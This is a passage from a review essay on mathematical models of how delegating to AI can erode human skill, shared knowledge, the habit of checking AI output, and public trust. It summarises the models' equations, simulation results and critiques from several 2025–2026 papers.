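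The much lower rates from the school data do not support the claim either. At those rates, a population with no capability would need about 350 years to get back to one half, but a population that delegated completely for ten years would lose only about 4% of its capability.

People therefore stay less skilled because they keep delegating, not because they have lost the ability to learn. Once they are much worse than AI at a task, they keep delegating it because AI does it better, so they get no practice. A hospital that could require its staff to work without AI for long enough would recover their skills. The loss becomes practically irreversible only if nobody has the power to require this, or if nobody will accept slower and poorer work in the meantime.

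Compulsory practice also helps before a collapse. Park and colleagues report that doing 20% of tasks without AI, or one day in a five-day week, preserves 92% more capability than requiring no practice. But the baseline is low. With K at 0.9, capability rises from 0.159 to 0.305, so the population still lacks about 70% of full capability.

| Tasks people must do without AI | Capability at K = 0.9 |
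|---|---|
| None | 0.159 |
| 10% | 0.218 |
| 20% | 0.305 |
| 30% | 0.418 |
| 40% | 0.528 |

Only the 40% rule raises capability above 0.5, the level that Park and colleagues classify as resilient. Unplanned practice also raises capability, which ends up at 0.346 if AI fails a quarter of the time and 0.127 if it never fails.

### What GPT-4 implies for the model

Park and colleagues estimate K for real AI systems by dividing each system's scores by those of human experts on four tests covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law. On this measure, OpenAI's GPT-4 reached 0.86 in March 2023, just past the threshold, and GPT-4.1 reached 0.96 in April 2025. In the simulations, a K of 0.95 leaves people with about a twentieth of full capability. Park and colleagues base their forgetting rates on four studies, in which the largest loss was 38%, for airline pilots after about twenty years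 of flying with autopilot.

Several explanations could reconcile the model with the absence of a visible collapse. Test scores may exaggerate how well AI does real work, and Park and colleagues treat their values of K as upper bounds. A harsher assessment of GPT-4's bar exam result would lower its K to 0.83, below the threshold. People may also delegate more slowly than the model assumes, because of habit, rules or distrust. Finally, the paper does not establish how many weeks or years a simulated step represents, so the collapse may already have begun.

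Any of these explanations could be right, but each makes the threshold less useful. A regulator who learned that a new system had a K of 0.86 could not tell whether a collapse was a year away, fifty years away or not coming at all. Park and colleagues write that current evidence supports their forgetting rates but not the existence of the threshold, which they call a hypothesis.

### How small differences grow

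Huang and Vishnoi (2026), in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation*, model one learner who faces similar tasks again and again. In the letters used above, with H for the learner's unaided skill and K for the AI's skill, their equations are

dH/dt = H(1 − H)[(1 − D)(1 − H) − ΔDH]

dD/dt = κD(1 − D)[(1 − H)² − (1 − K)²]

Here Δ is the strength of forgetting and κ is the speed at which the learner adjusts how much to delegate. The terms (1 − H)² and (1 − K)² are the expected errors of the learner and the AI. The learner delegates more whenever the AI's expected error is smaller than their own, and less whenever it is larger.

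This adjustment creates the tipping point. If a school fixes delegation at 30% of tasks and Δ is 2, skill settles at about 0.54 whatever the learner's initial skill. If learners choose how much to delegate, they end up with either full skill and no delegation or no skill and full delegation.

In one example, two trainees and an AI all start with a skill of 0.5, but one trainee delegates 30% of tasks and the other 36%. This difference determines the outcome because, with these starting skills, learning outweighs forgetting only when a trainee delegates less than one third of tasks. At 30%, learning is slightly greater (0.7 × 0.5 = 0.35, against 2 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.30), so the trainee becomes a little better than the AI, delegates less, practises more and eventually becomes an expert. At 36%, forgetting is slightly greater (0.36 against 0.32), so the trainee becomes a little worse than the AI,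 delegates more and eventually loses the skill.

A more capable AI lowers the share of tasks a trainee can delegate without becoming dependent. With K at 0.8, a trainee whose skill is 0.5 can delegate at most 11% of tasks, and the actual limit may be lower. The trainee who delegated 30% and became an expert with the weaker AI would become dependent on the stronger one.

Good results can hide a decline in skill. Huang and Vishnoi prove that a learner who starts out worse than the AI will eventually do worse with it than they would have without it, even if it helps at first. In their simulations, the period of apparent benefit can get much longer as AI improves. A teacher who looked only at marks would not notice the problem until the student had missed much of the practice.

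The proof depends on practice eventually making a person perfect and on the AI never improving. If AI stays ahead of the best people, the marks may never fall, and only a test without AI would reveal the loss of skill.

Huang and Vishnoi tried several variations, in which learners misjudge the AI, learn something from its answers, or get better answers from it when they are more skilled. They still found two lasting outcomes, though for many variations they relied on simulations rather than proofs. They have not yet fitted the model to real learners, and the data in their worked example are invented. They say it would count against the model if, among learners with equal initial skill, heavy early reliance on AI had no effect on later unaided skill, or if a stronger AI did not lower the amount of delegation at which learners tip into dependence.

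### Which assumptions researchers have measured

In all three models, skill fades and people delegate more when AI gives better results. If delegation stays fixed, each model has a single stable level of skill, so fading skill alone does not create a tipping point. A tipping point can occur even if relearning is not especially hard. In the model by Frigerio and colleagues, people with no skill improve fastest, but the group can still become trapped.

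Krakauer (2026), in *Competitive and Complementary Tools*, built a similar model of a single tool user and graded the evidence for its parts. Based on his grades and the other studies, the evidence is stronger for some of the models' shared assumptions than for others.

| Assumption | Where it appears | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Unused skill fades | All three models | Strong for skills that people stop using, mixed for skills they use with a tool |
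| People delegate more when AI does better than they do | All three models | Experiments support the direction, but not the exact equations |
| People ignore the effect on their future skill | All three models | Plausible, but the models assume it |
| AI-assisted results do not depend on the user's skill | The main version of each model | Doubtful where users must catch AI's mistakes |
| People with almost no skill relearn slowly | Park and colleagues; Huang and Vishnoi | Not established for people who have long relied on AI |
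| AI-assisted work loses value as it becomes alike | Frigerio and colleagues | Experiments find that the work becomes more alike; the size of the cost is an assumption |

Forgetting is the best-measured part. Krakauer cites an analysis of 53 studies in which people lost almost no skill immediately after training but about 1.4 standard deviations, a large drop, after a year without using it. Using a tool is different from stopping altogether, however. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) cites two reviews, of 79 and 54 classroom studies, which found that calculators improved students' mathematical skills. Park and colleagues argue that calculators are harmless because their scope is narrow, but in the paper's equations delegation can only reduce capability. Krakauer's distinction between tools may explain more. It separates tools that show users how to solve a problem, such as a map or an abacus,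 from those that mostly give instructions, such as satellite navigation.

The models' assumption that AI-assisted results do not depend on the user's skill matters especially for human oversight. If an experienced doctor catches an AI's mistakes and an unpractised one misses them, losing skill makes AI-assisted work worse too. That weakens the incentive to delegate, but only if someone notices the mistakes. If nobody does, the assumption appears to hold because the unpractised doctor seems to do just as well, even though patients get worse care.

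The models also assume that the best people can still beat AI. The state in which people keep their skill disappears once K reaches 1 in Park and colleagues' equations, or once b reaches the upward jump, just below 1, in Frigerio and colleagues' equations. There is then no threshold to stay below, and people who judge by results alone will end up delegating. People would keep practising such a task only for another reason, such as to be able to check the AI or to cope when it fails.

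Krakauer rates the evidence for two stable states as indirect and proposes an experiment to test for them. Researchers would gradually increase a group of people's access to an AI tool, then gradually reduce it, measuring how much they rely on the tool at each step. If their reliance fell along the same path it had risen, there would be no hysteresis. If they kept relying on the tool at levels of access where they had previously managed without it, that would be the first direct evidence for the models.

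## A mathematical model of the collapse of shared knowledge

A doctor relies mostly on what other doctors have learned, and a programmer relies on fixes that strangers wrote down. The models of skill loss leave out this shared knowledge and treat skill as something each person gains or loses alone. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026) model shared knowledge in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*. They find that it can shrink to nothing when AI gives everyone personal advice, even if the advice stays excellent.

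### Knowledge as a by-product

In the model by Acemoglu and colleagues, a good decision requires two kinds of knowledge. General knowledge applies to everyone, such as how a disease works or what a bond is. Context-specific knowledge concerns a single case, such as one patient's symptoms or one investor's retirement plans. The two are complements, meaning each is more useful with the other. The researchers assume an extreme version, in which knowing the details of a case is useless without the general knowledge to interpret them.

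People acquire both kinds of knowledge by making an effort to learn. A programmer who tracks down a rare bug is rewarded with a working program. If she posts the solution, she also adds a little to what all programmers know, but that mostly benefits strangers. In the model, people ignore this public benefit when they decide how hard to work, so general knowledge is a by-product of effort they make for their own benefit.

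In the main version of the model, AI advice supplies only context-specific knowledge, so it replaces the part of learning that people were rewarded for. People then put less effort into learning and produce less general knowledge as a by-product. This decline reinforces itself, because the next people to face such decisions have less general knowledge to work with, which makes their own effort less worthwhile, so they make even less of it.

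### When knowledge collapses

Let X be the accuracy of general knowledge. (Technically it is the precision, or one divided by the variance of the error in people's shared estimate.) From one cohort of decision-makers to the next, X changes to X′, where

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe) + s

Here e is each person's effort, I is the number of people who pool what they learn, and λ is the general knowledge that a unit of effort yields. The term s is the rate at which changes in the world, such as new diseases and new software, make old knowledge obsolete. If nobody makes an effort, 1/X grows by s with every cohort, so X falls towards zero.

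In the simplest case, a person's chance of a good decision is

G(X) × G(Y)

where G(X) is the chance of being right about general matters and G(Y) the chance of being right about one's own case. Y is the sum of what people know about their case at the outset, what they learn by effort, and the accuracy of the AI's advice. Because the two chances multiply, effort pays better when general knowledge is good. Because G levels off as Y rises, effort pays worse when the advice is good.

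The elasticity of effort, which is the percentage by which people increase their effort when the reward for it rises by 1%, determines whether a tipping point exists. The critical value is 4, at which people whose reward falls by 10% cut their effort by about a third.

The number 4 comes from the case where X is small. Keeping a small stock from shrinking takes effort proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so with an elasticity of ε, people supply effort proportional to X to the power ε/2. If ε is above 4, effort falls faster than X² as the stock shrinks, and a small stock shrinks to zero, whereas if ε is below 4, a small stock grows.

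| Elasticity of effort | Accuracy of AI advice | Where general knowledge settles |
|---|---|---|
| Below 4 | Any | At a single positive level, which is lower the better the advice |
| Above 4 | Below a critical value | At a high level or at zero, depending on the starting level |
| Above 4 | Above the critical value | At zero, whatever the starting level |

In the middle row, a tipping point separates the high level from zero. As the advice improves, the tipping point rises and the high level falls until they meet and disappear. The long-run stock then drops suddenly to zero, even though the AI has improved only slightly.

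### Better for each person, worse for everyone later

This numerical example uses the model's equations to show how the harm arises. The values are invented because Acemoglu and colleagues do not fit the model to data. The elasticity of effort is 10, λI is 100 and s is 0.25. A good decision is worth 1 point, and net value is measured after subtracting the cost of effort.

Without AI, people would be right about their own case 52% of the time if they made no effort, and studying it raises this to 86%. General knowledge is right 93% of the time. Both are right in 80% of decisions, and the net value is 0.67. The table shows the effects of AI's arrival on the cohort that first receives it and in the long run.

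| How often people who rely on the advice alone are right about their own case | Good decisions at first | Net value at first | Good decisions in the long run | Net value in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 80% | 0.67 | 80% | 0.67 |
| 78% | 81% | 0.76 | 79% | 0.74 |
| 83% | 82% | 0.78 | 78% | 0.75 |
| 86% | 82% | 0.81 | 72% | 0.71 |
| 89% | 83% | 0.83 | 0% | 0 |

The first cohort always gains from better advice, partly because the advice saves effort. With the best advice in the table, the share of good decisions falls from 83% in the first cohort to 76%, 70% and 66% in the next three. The second and third cohorts are still better off than people were without AI, because they study so little, but the fourth is worse off. No one in any cohort would gain by ignoring the advice, since one person's effort cannot restore the shared stock of knowledge.

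The long-run value peaks at an intermediate accuracy because improving advice that is already good helps little, while each further loss of general knowledge does more damage as the stock shrinks. Acemoglu and colleagues prove, under a mild technical condition, that welfare has a single peak whether the elasticity is above or below 4. When the elasticity is low, there is no tipping point, but increasingly accurate advice still gradually drives knowledge and welfare towards zero.

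The best accuracy can be close to the critical accuracy, at which the high-knowledge state disappears. In the illustration, the best accuracy corresponds to being right 83% of the time, and the critical accuracy to 87%. Acemoglu and colleagues show that, for very large communities, the best accuracy approaches a fixed fraction of the critical one, ε/(ε + 1), which is more than four fifths whenever there is a tipping point. A regulator who aimed for the best accuracy and overshot by a quarter would then cause the collapse.

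### When AI adds to the common stock

AI can also help people share what they learn, for example by finding and summarising what others have written. Acemoglu and colleagues model this by assuming that I, the number of people who pool their learning, grows exponentially with the AI's accuracy. General knowledge still shrinks towards zero as AI improves without limit if the growth rate is less than half the elasticity of effort. The more readily people give up learning, the faster I must grow with accuracy to prevent this collapse.

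AI also doesn't always pool knowledge well. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) presents a separate model, in which an AI system trains on people's beliefs and feeds a summary back to them. If the system updates too quickly, no weighting of its training data reliably improves what people learn across a broad range of settings. Systems trained on local or topic-specific data do improve what people learn.

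Another extension of the original model covers synthetic data, meaning information that AI generates without human learning. A program that becomes better at a game by playing against itself is an example. If this adds an amount q to general knowledge in each period, the equation becomes

1/X′ = 1/(X + λIe + q) + s

Since q does not depend on human effort, X can no longer fall to zero. Better advice still lowers X, though, and the lowest state may be poor. The outcome depends heavily on the size of q. In the illustration, suppose people use the most accurate advice, which caused a collapse without q. If AI adds a tenth as much general knowledge as people did before it arrived, people eventually make good decisions 76% of the time, and the net value is 0.75, higher than without AI. If AI adds only a hundredth as much, the figures are 56% and 0.56.

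People may also contribute to general knowledge even when they make little private effort. If their contribution scales with the square root of their effort, the critical elasticity rises from 4 to 8, which makes a tipping point less likely.

### A halt followed by a cap

For the case with a tipping point, Acemoglu and colleagues propose a remedy in two phases. First, a regulator withholds all AI advice, so that people have to learn for themselves and rebuild general knowledge above the tipping point. Then the regulator allows the advice again but permanently caps its accuracy at the level that is best in the long run. In the model, the regulator does this by adding random noise to the advice. The halt is unnecessary if general knowledge is still high enough, and the cap is unnecessary if AI is less accurate than the best level.

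The halt is needed because of hysteresis. In the illustration, a cap at the best accuracy is enough to restore general knowledge if that knowledge is right more than about 34% of the time. Between about 4% and 34%, only a halt works. Below that, even a complete halt fails, because people know too little for learning to be worth the effort. The formal result therefore assumes that society starts above the lower threshold.

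Acemoglu and colleagues judge policies by average welfare over an endless future, which weakens the case for the remedy. Under this measure, temporary harm doesn't affect the result, even if patients receive worse care during a halt that lasts for several generations. The regulator would also need to know in advance what level of accuracy is best. The MIT Stone Center's *Will AI lead to the collapse of collective knowledge?* (2026), a summary for a general audience, mentions that other policies to reduce reliance on AI may also work.

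Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, doubt that a cap is politically feasible, since no developer has a reason to make its product worse. They prefer strengthening the institutions that pool and check human knowledge, such as universities, professional bodies and open repositories. In the model this always raises welfare. But for large communities the critical accuracy grows only with the logarithm of I, the number of people who pool their learning, so each tenfold increase in I raises the critical accuracy by the same fixed amount. If AI keeps improving steadily, better pooling delays the collapse but does not rule it out.

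### An unmeasured elasticity

Kallel and El Louadi accept that AI may erode shared knowledge, but object that the result depends on the elasticity of effort, which nobody has measured. They expect it to vary widely. Doctors, lawyers and engineers face legal liability and have licences and reputations to protect, so they may keep learning even when AI answers well. People whose only reason to learn is to get a task done may stop quickly. Knowledge could then collapse in one field but not in another, and an average for the whole economy would not show the difference.

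They suggest comparing teams or firms that receive capable AI assistants at different times and measuring how much their members then contribute to public repositories and documentation. Researchers would have to check whether the contributions had stopped or moved elsewhere. Questions on Stack Overflow, a forum for programmers, could have fallen partly because people now discuss the same problems in private.

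Such a study would be useful but could not settle whether the elasticity is above 4. Kallel and El Louadi define the elasticity as how strongly effort responds to the accuracy of AI, whereas the critical value of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its reward. Converting one to the other requires estimating how far AI lowers the reward. They acknowledge that their design would measure the effect of adopting AI on visible contributions, rather than the deeper parameter in the model.

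One of their proposed tests does not fit the original model. They expect AI advice to deteriorate once general knowledge has declined, and they would count lasting quality as evidence against the theory. But Acemoglu and colleagues treat the accuracy of the advice as a constant. In their model, the advice becomes useless because people can no longer interpret it, so decades of steady quality would neither support nor undermine the model. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (Baumann and Akçay, 2026) does model a decline in quality, caused by AI training on its own earlier output.

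Kallel and El Louadi also argue that AI may give rise to new kinds of knowledge, which a model with two fixed categories cannot count. They point to a long history of false alarms, going back to Socrates' warning that writing would make people forgetful. They concede that AI may be different, because it can do the reasoning, whereas writing only stored the results.

### Do AI's discoveries replenish what people know?

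Kallel and El Louadi's strongest objection is that the model assumes AI cannot create general knowledge. They cite AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts protein structures, because biologists everywhere can use its predictions. The objection applies only to the main version of the model, since the extension with synthetic data drops the assumption. But most of the headline results come from the main version.

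Mathematics is a much harder test. On October 6, 2026, OpenAI released 722 AI-written manuscripts on 372 open problems. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that the manuscripts fully solve 63% of the problems and settle special cases of another 27%. For 42% there is a complete proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. An average result took about three hours of ordinary computing.

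AI can therefore create general knowledge, at least in mathematics. Acemoglu and colleagues list formal proof checking among the activities where AI can produce something new, because a computer can check whether the result is correct. They intend the main version of their model for fields where checking is slow or expensive. Lean cannot check whether a new way of running a hospital ward is better than the old one, so success in mathematics is weak evidence of how much AI would add to that kind of knowledge.

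Even in mathematics, a proof does not automatically add to X, which measures what the next cohort of people knows. DeMillo and Lipton (2026), in *The Industrialization of Noise*, argue that a result becomes shared knowledge only after mathematicians have read, criticised and absorbed it. They regard OpenAI's release as harmful because hundreds of dense manuscripts compete for limited human attention. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, notes a related concern that the proofs give no insight.

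The computer scientist Scott Aaronson is more hopeful. He writes in *The Mathocalypse* (2026) that if mathematicians came to understand the ideas in all 372 solutions, they could use them to do many new things, some of practical value. AI may also make understanding easier. In *YAPOAI (Yet Another Post on AI)*, Idrissi (2026) describes asking AI models to explain unfamiliar mathematics, though he has other models look for errors and then reads the arguments critically himself. In the mathematical model, such help raises λ, the general knowledge gained per unit of effort.

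In the illustration, an inflow a tenth as large as mathematicians' own former contribution was enough to prevent the collapse, so they would not have to absorb everything. However, the extension assumes that the inflow does not depend on human effort. Absorbing a proof takes years of training and then close reading, and people may give up both. The Straits Times' *‘Breathtaking’, ‘devastating’* (2026) reports that experts expect the upheaval to affect students most, especially graduate students about to join the profession. If fewer of them stay, people could absorb fewer theorems each year even as AI output grows. The inflow would then shrink along with human effort, and could become too small to prevent the collapse just when it is most needed.

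Aaronson adds a proviso that raises the possibility that people might also leave it to AI to understand and apply the ideas. Decisions could then remain good while people knew very little, contrary to the model's assumption that advice is worthless to those who cannot interpret it. People would lose the ability to check the decisions, but the model leaves out this loss because it measures welfare only as the value of decisions minus the cost of effort.

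The mathematician Matt Baker has used AI to prove and formalise new theorems and calls it a fantastic tool. But in *Some late-night thoughts on AI and the future of research in mathematics*, Baker (2026) says the real question is how to protect what needs protecting before it is "irreversibly destroyed".

### The missing older generation

In the model, members of a cohort are all alike and make their decisions once, before the next cohort replaces them. Robbins objects in *Your LLM needs a grandmother* that real generations overlap. She draws on anthropological research suggesting that humans evolved long lives partly because women past childbearing age helped feed and raise the young. Older experts likewise teach, write standards and correct mistakes. Their reward is the success of those they teach, or their own reputation, so good AI advice does not remove their reason to work.

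If even a small part of the population contributes in this way, general knowledge cannot fall to zero. Robbins points out that the contribution plays the same mathematical role as synthetic data. It also more clearly adds to what people know, because the experts understand what they pass on. She proposes senior posts in medicine, law, engineering and education for people who evaluate and correct the knowledge that AI produces.

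The objection is correct about the state of zero knowledge, but a society could still settle at a low level of it, as it does when AI adds a hundredth of what people used to add. Older experts were once beginners, so if AI discourages one generation from learning, there will be fewer experts thirty years later, and their contribution will shrink too.

Knowledge can also erode in a model with overlapping generations. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (Ide, 2025) describes beginners who accept low wages to work alongside experts and learn practical knowledge that no manual contains. When machines become cheap enough, experts use them for the routine tasks that beginners used to do. Beginners then meet fewer experts and learn less, so they have less to pass on when they become experts. In the worst of three long-run outcomes, which Ide calls "Learning Breakdown",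 practical knowledge gradually erodes and the economy stops growing.

Ide also makes a rough calculation for the United States, but stresses that it is not a forecast. If AI took over 30% of entry-level tasks, annual growth in output per person would fall by about 0.35 percentage points. This slower growth would cancel an initial productivity gain of 7% within 20 years, and by 2100 output would be about 14% lower than without AI. The calculation leaves out any innovation that AI might stimulate.

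In a milder variant, firms create new junior jobs after twenty years and growth returns to its old rate. But the stock of practical knowledge stays permanently smaller than it would have been, because the learning that a generation of beginners missed is never made up.

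## Mathematical models of verification and public trust

The models of skill and shared knowledge track what people know and how good their decisions are, but mostly leave out verification, which means checking an AI system's output before relying on it. Other models from 2026 describe two ways oversight could fail. People might stop checking AI's answers because nobody around them checks, or a public controversy might grow until trust in the institutions that use AI collapses.

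### Skipping checks because others do

*Modeling AI Overreliance as a Complex Adaptive System* (Biswas, 2026) simulates 400 people who each face 100 tasks in a row. A person can solve each task alone, accept the AI's answer unchecked, or verify it. Solving and verifying take effort, especially on hard tasks. People weigh the options using their own ability and their current trust in the AI, and usually pick the one that looks best.

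Only people who verify an answer find out for certain whether it was right. Those who accept it unchecked get a vaguer and more favorable impression of the answer, so someone who rarely checks is slow to discover that an AI performs poorly.

Biswas then adds social proof, the tendency to treat what others do as normal. Accepting an unchecked answer becomes more attractive the more of a person's contacts did so on the last task. This creates a reinforcing feedback loop. For example, a junior lawyer who sees colleagues paste in AI-drafted citations without checking them may decide that checking is unnecessary, and the next junior lawyer then sees one more colleague who doesn't check.

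Social proof has a large effect when the AI is poor and the tasks are hard. It reduces the share of tasks on which people verify the AI's answer from 29.2% to 0.4%, and raises overreliance from 0.303 to 0.513. Overreliance is the average score over all tasks, where a task scores 1 if someone accepts a wrong answer unchecked, ½ if they accept a partly correct answer unchecked, and 0 otherwise.

Contact between people isn't enough to cause the collapse. When people learn from one another's experiences with the AI but aren't influenced by one another's shortcuts, their opinions of the AI converge and overreliance stays at 0.30 to 0.31, whether or not the network has a few very well-connected people. Such people matter only if others adopt their opinions directly. In that case, overreliance falls to 0.272 if the best-connected people start out wary of the AI, for example.

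Biswas also tests changes to feedback design, meaning what an AI product shows users about other people's behaviour. In the table, "regret" is the value people lose by not making the best available choice.

| Change to the product | Share of tasks on which people verify | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| None (people see others' unchecked use) | 0.04 | 0.22 |
| People also see when others verify | 1.00 | 0.07 |
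| The pull of others' unchecked use is 40% weaker | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| Verifying costs 75% less effort | 0.12 | 0.24 |

Biswas concludes that changing what people see others do works better than making checks easier, but the comparison is uneven. In the second row, seeing others verify influences people more than three times as strongly as seeing them skip it, and recovery is only partial when that influence is weaker. Measuring regret also puts easier checks at a disadvantage. Regret can rise even if nobody is worse off, because easier checks also improve the best available choice.

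### The threshold in the simplified model

To find out whether social proof creates a tipping point, Biswas simplifies the model to identical people with two options, accepting an answer unchecked or being careful. If u is the share of people who accept unchecked answers, the share at the next step is

u′ = 1 / (1 + e^(−θ(su − c)))

Here s is the strength of social influence, and c is the net advantage of care, which is the gain from being careful minus the effort it takes, on a scale where a correct answer is worth 1. The decisiveness θ describes how reliably people pick the better option. At θ = 10, they pick an option that is better by 0.1 about 73% of the time.

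A small rise in u leads to a rise θsu(1 − u) times as large at the next step. If this multiplier is below 1 everywhere, disturbances fade and there is a single stable state. Since u(1 − u) is at most ¼, the multiplier can exceed 1 only if θs is greater than 4.

With θ = 10 and s = 0.5, θs is 5, so two stable states are possible. They also require a suitable value of c. The limits lie where the multiplier is exactly 1, which means u(1 − u) = 0.2, so u is about 0.276 or 0.724. Setting u′ equal to u and solving for c gives

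c = su − (1/θ) ln(u / (1 − u))

which is about 0.234 for the first value of u and 0.266 for the second. Two stable states exist only if the net advantage of care lies between these numbers. At c = 0.25, for example, the group can settle with about 14% of people accepting unchecked answers or with about 86%.

If the advantage of care, c, slowly shrinks, perhaps because deadlines get tighter, unchecked use rises gradually to 28% and then jumps to 89% as c falls below 0.234. Restoring c to 0.25 doesn't reverse the jump. Unchecked use falls back only when c rises above 0.266, so the simplified model has hysteresis, though over a very narrow range.

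### Why the full simulation has no jump

The full simulation shows no hysteresis. Biswas ran it from a low and a high starting level of trust, and both runs reached the same final state at every strength of social influence. Verification declined smoothly as social influence increased. Raising θ to 30 made no difference, although in the simplified model with s = 0.5 it widens the range that allows two stable states about eightfold, to between 0.121 and 0.379.

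Biswas gives several reasons. The advantage of care changes as tasks vary and people revise their trust, so it may leave the range that allows two stable states. Chance also affects the results in a group of 400. The simulated people also differ from one another, which matters most for other models.

When the simplified model is changed to include differences between people, a small rise in unchecked use can fade instead of growing. Suppose the advantage of care is 0.15 for half of a profession and 0.35 for the other half. The average is 0.25, in the middle of the range for two stable states. If everyone had this average advantage and half of them accepted unchecked answers, an extra percentage point of unchecked use would cause a rise of 1.25 points at the next step, and the rise would keep growing. In the mixed profession, the same extra point causes a rise of only 0.98 points, which then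 fades. Most people in the first half already skip the check, and most in the second half check whatever others do, so one more example would sway fewer people.

The mixed profession therefore has a single stable state, but that state is very sensitive to the average advantage of care. If the advantage falls by 0.01, unchecked use rises from 50% to about 75%. Restoring the 0.01 brings it back to 50%. Someone watching the rise could easily mistake it for a tipping point, because only the fall back to 50% would show that it is reversible.

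Physicists who study collective behaviour have long known this effect. In *Theory of collective opinion shifts*, Michard and Bouchaud show that opinion jumps only if imitation is strong enough relative to the differences between people, so a more diverse population can withstand more imitation without a jump. They compare the theory with data on birth rates, mobile phone sales and concert applause. Applause sometimes dies away gradually and sometimes stops abruptly, as the theory predicts for weak and strong imitation respectively. In *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, Bouchaud (2012) applies the same mathematics to trust, including its overnight collapse when the bank Lehman Brothers failed in 2008.

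A simplified model can thus have a tipping point that a richer version of the same model lacks. The trap in the skill model by Frigerio and colleagues also shrank or disappeared once they tracked each person's skill separately. A threshold derived for identical people is weak evidence about a real profession until someone has tested whether it still appears when people differ. The richer model isn't conclusive either, because real people may be more alike, or imitate each other more, than Biswas's simulated ones. A profession whose members share the same training, software and deadlines would be more prone to a jump than one whose members work in many different ways.

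Biswas expects overreliance to build up gradually in practice, which would make it harder to notice than a collapse. It would also be easier to reverse, because in the full simulation people resume checking when the social pressure weakens. But someone would still have to notice the decline and reduce the pressure.

### Do people really copy unchecked use?

The collapse depends on social proof, for which the evidence is indirect. Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025), in *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, asked American parents how much they would pay for a three-month AI subscription for their teenager. The amount rose by more than 60% when the share of other teenagers using AI went from 20% to 80%. Follow-up experiments suggest the parents felt pressure to keep up, since their opinion of the AI's quality hardly changed. A warning that AI could harm mathematical skills didn't lower what parents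 would pay, but it raised from 44% to 57% the share who would prefer a world where no students could use AI. People may therefore follow a trend they would like to see stopped.

*Would I regret being different?* (Kornowicz, Pape and Thommes, 2025) reports an experiment in which participants imagined being a new consultant whose report disappointed a client. They reported more regret if they imagined using an AI tool than if they imagined asking a senior analyst, but the difference was smaller when using AI was normal at the firm. This gives people who want to avoid regret a reason to do what their colleagues do.

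Both experiments concern whether people use AI, not whether they check it. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) comes closer to measuring checking. Participants who saw other people's judgements alongside an AI's advice relied on the AI less, regardless of how often those people agreed with it, which is the opposite of a simple herd effect. However, a colleague who accepts an AI's answer without reading it only sets an example to follow and doesn't provide the second opinion that an independent judgement does.

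None of these experiments measures s, how strongly one person's unchecked use leads another to skip the check. Observed rates of checking, such as the approval rates for Claude Code, do not measure it either, because people may skip checks for reasons unrelated to their colleagues. Biswas suggests a long-running experiment that varies whether people see others verify answers or accept them unchecked.

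Biswas also keeps the AI's quality fixed, which rules out a possible balancing feedback. *Who Pays for the Knowledge Models Copy?* (Le, 2026) models AI systems that train on what their users write. People can find out a fact themselves, ask the AI, or ask the AI and check its answer. When too many people ask without checking, outdated answers fill the training data and the AI gets worse. Checking then becomes more worthwhile, so more people do it.

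Suppose that a correct answer is worth 1, finding it yourself takes effort equivalent to 0.3, and checking the AI's answer takes effort equivalent to 0.05. The population settles into a stable mix of people who check and people who don't, and the AI is right about 93% of the time. Some people keep checking as long as the effort of checking is below 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. Above that, people stop checking and the AI is right only 70% of the time, which leaves people no better off than if the AI did not exist.

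Making AI output easier to check is the main remedy in Le's model and the least effective one in Biswas's. The results differ because people in Le's model switch to whatever has worked best, whereas people in Biswas's are also drawn to whatever is common. Le's assumption is more plausible where mistakes show up quickly, as when a programmer's unchecked code crashes the same afternoon, and Biswas's where they show up late, as when a lawyer's unchecked contract may not cause trouble for ten years. Neither model has been fitted to data from real users.

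### When a scandal dies out

A scandal over AI in government, such as a welfare system that wrongly cuts off people's benefits, may pass within weeks or keep growing. Lai, Liang and Huang (2026), in *Stability of AI Governance Systems*, look for the condition that decides which happens. In their model, people's trust depends on their inherent attitude, on the trust of those around them and on the current level of controversy. Controversy depends on past controversy and on trust. If everyone is alike, the equations reduce to

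T′ = aT − bS + constant

S′ = kT + gS + constant

where T is trust and S is controversy. The number a is the share of current trust that carries over to the next step, and b is the damage that controversy does to trust. The number g is the amount of new controversy that each unit of old controversy leaves behind, because people remember it and because one dispute sets off another. The last number, k, is the effect of trust on controversy.

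The stability condition is that a growth factor G must be less than 1. This factor is the number by which the effects of a shock are eventually multiplied at each step, so it measures whether each round of public reaction is smaller than the one before. At G = 0.9 the effects shrink by 10% a step, and at G = 1.1 they grow by 10%. For the simplified equations,

G = ½[a + g + √((a − g)² − 4bk)]

as long as the number under the root is not negative. (If it is negative, trust and controversy swing up and down, and a different formula applies.)

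A person's inherent trust appears only in the constants, which affect where trust settles but not G. The level of trust therefore doesn't determine how stable it is. Suppose one hypothetical country has high trust and g = 0.98, another has low trust and g = 0.70, and trust has a negligible effect on controversy in both. Ten steps after a scandal, about 82% of the extra controversy remains in the first country and 3% in the second, even though the first would have looked safer in an opinion poll taken before the scandal.

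Stable trust is not necessarily a good sign. Lai and colleagues point out that a scandal may fade either because the government repaired the harm or because the victims gave up. Low trust in an unreliable system may also be deserved. If so, a quick return to that low level would not be a failure.

### Why the model has no point of no return

Lai and colleagues say explicitly that they do not model irreversible tipping. Their equations are linear, so a large shock fades or grows at the same rate as a small one. A scandal changes trust and controversy but leaves a, b, g and k unchanged, so it cannot make a stable system unstable. Only a lasting change in how people or the media react can do that. If g rises above the limit, recovery becomes possible again once g falls back below that same limit, so there is no hysteresis.

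The model also has no second stable state for a society to fall into. When the system is unstable, the effects of a shock grow until trust moves outside the model's 0-to-2 scale and its values become meaningless. Lai and colleagues write that real trust probably has tipping points and hysteresis, which a linear model does not capture. A slow recovery after a real scandal would not prove this, however, because the linear model also produces a slow recovery when its growth factor is just below 1.

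### Does trust amplify controversy?

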